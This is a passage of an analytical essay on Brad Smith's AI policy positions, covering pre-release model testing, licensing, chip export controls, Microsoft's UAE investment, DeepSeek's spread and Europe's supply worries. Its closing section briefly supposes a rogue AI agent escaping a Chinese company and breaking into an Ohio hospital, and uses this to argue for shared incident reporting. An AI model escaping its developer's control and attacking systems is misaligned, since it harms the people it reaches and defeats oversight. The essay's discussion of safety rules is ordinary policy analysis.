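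Evaluators can still usefully test whether a model finds serious software flaws or helps someone make a biological weapon, and delay its release if it is too capable. Their approval would mean that they had looked for particular dangers and found them tolerable, not that the model was safe. Because they will miss some dangers, the incident reports matter as much as the approval. Aviation works this way, and investigators' findings after a crash often change the rules for later designs.

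### The nuclear comparison

Smith does not seem to have proposed an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he used it as a model for his 2017 proposal on cyberattacks. OpenAI's leaders made the well-known proposal for such an AI agency in May 2023, calling for it to inspect work on superintelligence. When Smith spoke in Washington three days later, he took his examples from elevators, banking and aircraft instead.

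His 2023 plan partly resembled nuclear controls, since it would have kept dangerous models in licensed, guarded places and used export controls to stop theft. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium to check that none is missing, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original.

### Why Britain

When asked who should lead on global rules, Smith chose Britain because of its AI Security Institute, which he called "the best" at testing models. He also thought it helped that people in Washington see London differently from Brussels. An American administration that dislikes the AI Act might accept test results from Britain more readily than orders from the EU.

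The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it cannot block a release even if it finds a danger. Britain would have to pass a law to give it that power, and other countries would have to decide whether to accept the institute's findings. For Microsoft, British leadership would probably mean expert testing with lighter obligations than the EU imposes.

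Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute in 2023, now advises Microsoft. This is weak evidence that Smith's praise for the institute is biased, because Sunak took the job after leaving office and a Labour government has run the institute since July 2024. Many people also share Smith's opinion of its technical skill.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics say licensing protects large companies from small ones. In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licenses for AI models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the industry further. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Neither criticism was aimed only at Microsoft, but the newsletter The Business Index asked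 in *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) whether the company was "building a moat".

In 2023, Smith himself raised the suspicion that his plan was only about big companies. He admitted that Microsoft had a place at every layer of it but called that view a huge mistake. He said many people would build models and startups would write applications.

This answers only part of the objection, because startups that write applications are Microsoft's customers and the critics were worried about its competitors. The requirement to run powerful models in licensed data centers would have been especially hard on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot control where other people run them. The objection applies less to the October proposals. Incident reports are a small burden for a careful small company, and tests limited to frontier models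 would fall mainly on Microsoft, its partners and its largest rivals.

Microsoft's lobbying is some evidence for the critics' view. The company spent roughly $10 million a year on federal lobbying in 2023 and 2024. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses rather than on those that build general models. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft and other large technology companies were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Congress had not passed a strong federal law that might have justified such a ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. But Smith said in July 2025 that Microsoft would probably sign the EU's code of practice for general AI models, and the company did sign it, while Meta refused.

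Smith does not seem to have endorsed calls to slow AI down, including the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026. His June remark about the accelerator suggests that he would leave that choice to each developer. But his October proposal might slow the leading companies whether or not they wanted it to, because a government that could refuse to approve a model could also delay it for months.

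## Competition with China and the spread of American AI

Smith thinks the United States will win its AI race with China if the rest of the world adopts American technology. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the number one factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, he calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most of the economy, as electricity did. He argues that countries gain more from using such a technology widely than from inventing it, that suppliers who enter a market early are hard to dislodge, and that buyers choose suppliers they trust. He concludes that Washington should help American companies sell AI abroad quickly and avoid giving foreign customers reasons to doubt them.

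### The lesson of electricity

Smith's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first with ironworking. The United States overtook it in the 1800s by using electricity and machine tools more broadly than any other country, then led again with computer chips and software. In his January 2025 Microsoft essay, *The golden opportunity for American AI*, Smith gives much of the credit to training. Apprenticeships spread ironworking in Britain, and American land-grant colleges trained the mechanical engineers who spread machine tools. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a similar argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

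But this is a history of countries using technology at home. Using machine tools made American factories more productive, whether or not foreigners bought any. This history supports Smith's request for more training of American workers, but it also implies that Kenya would be the main beneficiary of wide AI use there. His case for exports therefore depends on revenue from foreign customers and the influence a supplier has over customers who can't easily leave.

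National usage is also a poor measure of who is winning, because the United Arab Emirates ranks above the United States on it, and few people would conclude that the Emirates are ahead in AI overall. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that 59.4% of people in the Emirates and 58.6% in Singapore used generative AI, while the share in every other country was below half.

The electricity comparison also fails because a country that rents AI from an American cloud depends on the supplier every day. A country that bought American generators in 1900 could run them with its own coal and engineers, and the manufacturer could not turn them off.

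Electricity also did little to speed up the invention of better generators, while AI already helps with AI research. A country with the best models might therefore increase its lead before the rest of the world had widely adopted AI. Smith's argument works best if AI changes the economy gradually, and he expects it to, saying its effect on jobs will take 25 years.

### Huawei and the first mover

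Smith says the contest for foreign markets "likely will be won by the fastest first mover". His main example is telecommunications equipment. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and set the international standards. Then Huawei improved its products, China's government subsidized their sale, and they became the backbone of many countries' networks.

The first movers lost in that story, so it is better evidence that a subsidized product can push out an established one. Smith is right that equipment is expensive to remove once installed. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027 to do it.

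AI models are easier to replace than phone masts. A developer can often switch to another company's model by changing some code and rerunning tests. Switching is much harder for a government that keeps its records, office software and security systems in one company's cloud. So Smith's argument about early suppliers is strongest for cloud services, the product Microsoft most wants to sell.

### DeepSeek and trust

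The spread of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is some evidence against the idea that buyers choose mainly on trust. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that its popularity was rising rapidly across Africa. DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free and licenses its model for anyone to use and modify.

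Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). That report puts the share in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe between 11% and 14%, while the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. Both reports rely on Microsoft's research, which draws on usage data from the company's own products, so the African figures are rough.

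American companies offer little or no service in Russia, Iran and Cuba, so trust can hardly explain why people there use DeepSeek instead of ChatGPT. Elsewhere, DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Price and availability seem to explain most of the pattern in where DeepSeek is used. Trust probably matters more to banks and ministries with sensitive records, which are Microsoft's usual customers.

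Smith told the senators that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app because of concerns about data security and propaganda. Microsoft did offer DeepSeek's open model on Azure. The distinction is reasonable, since a model running in Microsoft's data centers does not send data to China. Hosting the model also lets Microsoft earn money when a customer picks a Chinese model.

Smith has long seen China as close behind the United States in AI. In April 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was one of three organizations at the forefront, along with Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the gap was usually a matter of months. In January 2025 he wrote that American companies "currently have better technology, from chips to AI models to software applications". Less than three weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap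 model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's best public model.

In January 2026 Smith told the Financial Times that China, "unlike a year ago", had competitive open models, as quoted in telecomlive's *Microsoft president Brad Smith has a message for Donald Trump*. His earlier estimate that the gap was a matter of months held up well, although the Beijing Academy turned out to matter less than companies such as DeepSeek.

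### Which chip controls he accepts

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other adversaries could not buy them at all. Most of the world fell into Tier Two and faced caps on how much they could buy. Even an American cloud company with special approval could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier Two country.

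Smith criticized the caps on February 27 in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. Tier Two included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft had data centers. He said customers there now worried about getting enough computing power and would turn to China. He had just announced a $700 million expansion in Warsaw, and he said workers in Indiana made electrical generators for the Polish data centers.

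He accepted much of the rest of the rule. He wanted to keep advanced chips away from adversaries and to require secure, certified data centers, whose operators would have to prevent the diversion of chips to China and the use of advanced AI services by adversaries. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to approve licenses faster and enforce the rules better. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, which would have helped cloud companies get scarce chips.

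His warning about China was less convincing for chips than for models. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China. A Polish company that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips would have struggled to buy replacements from Huawei.

The caps also kept most of the world's advanced computing power in the United States and its closest allies, where no other government could seize it or use it as leverage. Security standards can't do this, and Smith responded to the point only indirectly, by saying that a solid majority of Microsoft's computing power would stay in America anyway.

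The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, five days after his testimony, that it would rescind the rule. This removed the caps, but also the security standards he had wanted to keep. Companies still needed export licenses for many countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

### The United Arab Emirates

On November 3, 2025, Smith announced that Microsoft would spend $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates from 2023 through 2029. About $7.3 billion of that was for the period through the end of 2025, including a $1.5 billion stake in G42, the country's state-backed AI company, and more than $4.6 billion for data centers. The remaining $7.9 billion was for further construction and local running costs.

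Microsoft counts the chips as equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia model. Under Biden, it got licenses to bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as much newer GB300s. These would nearly quadruple Microsoft's computing power in the country. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story, describes the shipment as more than 60,000 chips, but the actual number would be several times smaller because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s. The story also notes that President Trump had just said on television that only the United States would have the most advanced chips.

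The safeguards are based partly on an agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed in April 2024 after consulting both governments. It requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are. Microsoft put the chips it imported in its own data centers, where it could control access to them.

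Critics thought the exports undermined the restrictions on China by opening a possible back channel through a country friendly to Beijing, according to *Microsoft’s $15.2B UAE investment turns Gulf State into test case*. They had some reason to worry, because G42 had once used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies. G42 said it had given up both under American pressure. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's ties to China.

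A Chinese company could more easily set up a business in Dubai and rent Microsoft's GB300 chips remotely than steal them from a data center, so keeping the chips out of Chinese hands depends largely on how well Microsoft checks its customers. Outsiders can't easily judge those checks because they can't see the audits. Smith's post does not mention surveillance, another possible misuse, although he campaigned for limits on it in 2018 and the Emirati government watches its residents closely.

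Smith joined G42's board in 2024. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), he said that Microsoft had nearly run out of capacity in the UAE and that G42 should eventually get its own licenses. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 later that month. Smith's argument about trusted American operators would be harder to apply to those chips, because an Emirati company would own them.

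The Emirates' experience supports Smith's theory in one respect. Despite close ties to China, the country built much of its AI on American chips and models, and accepted American conditions to get them. But the Emirates are rich, and most of the countries where DeepSeek is spreading don't have the money to do the same.

### The AI divide

In February 2026, Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that people in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used AI at about twice the rate of people in the Global South. At Davos a month earlier, Smith had said that AI use in most of Africa was below 10%, according to GZERO Media (2026). Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030, but Hersey reported that Smith told a summit in Delhi this was "not nearly enough".

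In Delhi, Smith compared the gap to unequal access to electricity, which he said had widened economic differences for more than a century. The comparison is fair, and the two problems overlap, since more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. New Kerala's *Microsoft Urges Action to Close Widening AI Divide* gives his figures for the second half of 2025, when usage rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Since the North started with nearly twice the usage, usage grew at about the same proportional rate in both.

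Smith changed his mind about public money. In January 2025 he wrote that matching Chinese subsidies with American public spending was not the priority, though development banks might help in some places. A year later, according to heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets*, he was urging those banks to invest to keep China from extending its position. Poor countries need data centers and power lines that private investors won't pay for, but the money would also create customers for Microsoft.

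Closing the divide and beating China can be conflicting goals. A free Chinese model helps a student in Addis Ababa who can't afford an American subscription, and according to Microsoft's own report, DeepSeek removed financial and technical barriers. If Smith cared only about access, he would have to welcome such models. He could argue that relying on a Chinese supplier exposes a country to the risk of censorship or spying, but he would then have to explain why relying on an American one is safer.

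### Europe and certainty of supply

Digital sovereignty, a country's control over the computing, data and AI models it depends on, became a more urgent concern in Europe after Trump returned to office. In Brussels in April 2025, Smith promised that Microsoft would challenge in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe. He said it would also keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could keep the services running if Microsoft lost in court.

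The next month, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Trump had sanctioned, had lost his Microsoft email account. Smith said Microsoft had never stopped serving the court itself. That distinction did little to reassure European officials who could imagine being sanctioned too.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made things worse. A British lawmaker said that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and a French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith told Nolan that foreigners had misread the withdrawal, because Washington had wanted to take the model away from everyone, including Americans. He may be right about the motive, but foreign users still lost access.

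He was more persuasive about the remedy. Customers need "access to markets and access to supply", he said, and "the two go together". The first means that foreign governments let American companies compete, and the second that Washington doesn't cut off those companies' customers. In 2025 he had asked mainly for permission to ship chips, but now he was also asking his own government to act more predictably.

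A promise to sue is a weak guarantee because a court can take months to rule on a shutdown that can be carried out in an hour. The US government could offer more by publishing its reasons for withdrawing a model, giving notice where it safely can, and letting hospitals keep an older version in the meantime. But it could not promise uninterrupted supply without giving up the power to stop a dangerous model, and Smith has defended its use of that power.

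### Microsoft's Chinese customers and suppliers

Microsoft's own business in China has shrunk. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report, found that at least 15 of Microsoft's branch offices and joint ventures there had closed in five years. China accounted for 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024. Microsoft considered leaving in 2023 but stayed, partly for the engineers and partly because it profited from serving Chinese companies abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) reported further cuts that June, as China and the US tightened their data laws.

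Microsoft's business in China brings in such a small share of its revenue that it is unlikely to explain Smith's views on the country, but it does complicate his claims about trust. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days.

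Microsoft's dependence on Chinese suppliers matters more. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to ban imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, the parts that carry data over fiber-optic cables inside data centers. Officials feared that Beijing could use them to steal data or disrupt service. Microsoft and other companies lobbied against the ban, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), another Reuters story, published by AsiaOne. Chinese firms have two-thirds of the world market for transceivers, and American makers can't yet replace them. Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction and 134 more planned.

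The companies argued that a ban could slow construction and erase the United States' lead over China. That is consistent with Smith's emphasis on speed, but less so with his warning about Huawei, which concerned countries that came to rely on Chinese network equipment. The House committee on China said that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies "should not be wiring America's data centres". Officials were considering a compromise that would ban only the fastest new transceivers, which factories won't make in volume until 2028. That would give American suppliers time to expand, and seems better than either an immediate ban or no ban.

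### Racing under common rules

Talk of a race can discourage caution. Smith had stopped campaigning for licenses by 2025, when he testified about winning such a race. That February, he praised Vice President Vance for wanting lighter rules. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Smith and the three other executives at the May hearing urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

His claim about first movers is also one of the best arguments against his later call to evaluate frontier models before release. If the fastest supplier wins a market for decades, a three-month delay for testing could do a supplier great harm. But the Huawei story and the ease of switching models suggest that a short delay would usually do little lasting damage. Smith can support both the contest and the evaluations if he gives up the strongest version of his claim about speed, just as Boeing and Airbus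 compete fiercely under binding safety rules.

Smith has been less clear about China's role in setting AI rules. In January 2025 he praised cooperation on AI rules among democracies in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, a group that excludes China. In October 2026 he asked for global rules with Britain in the lead, but he does not seem to have said whether China should help write them or have to follow them. His 2017 proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention would have made little sense without China, because its government was among those whose hacking worried him.

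The same is true of rogue AI agents. An agent that escapes from a company in Shenzhen can break into a hospital in Ohio, and the hospital would want an incident report from the Chinese company. Beijing might refuse if it thought the rules were meant to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets, and Smith's talk of winning gives it some reason to think so. British leadership need not be an obstacle, since China attended Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration. Other countries could also require the same tests of any model their governments buy, whether from Microsoft or DeepSeek. That would give Chinese companies a reason to take part even without a treaty, though people could still download untested models.
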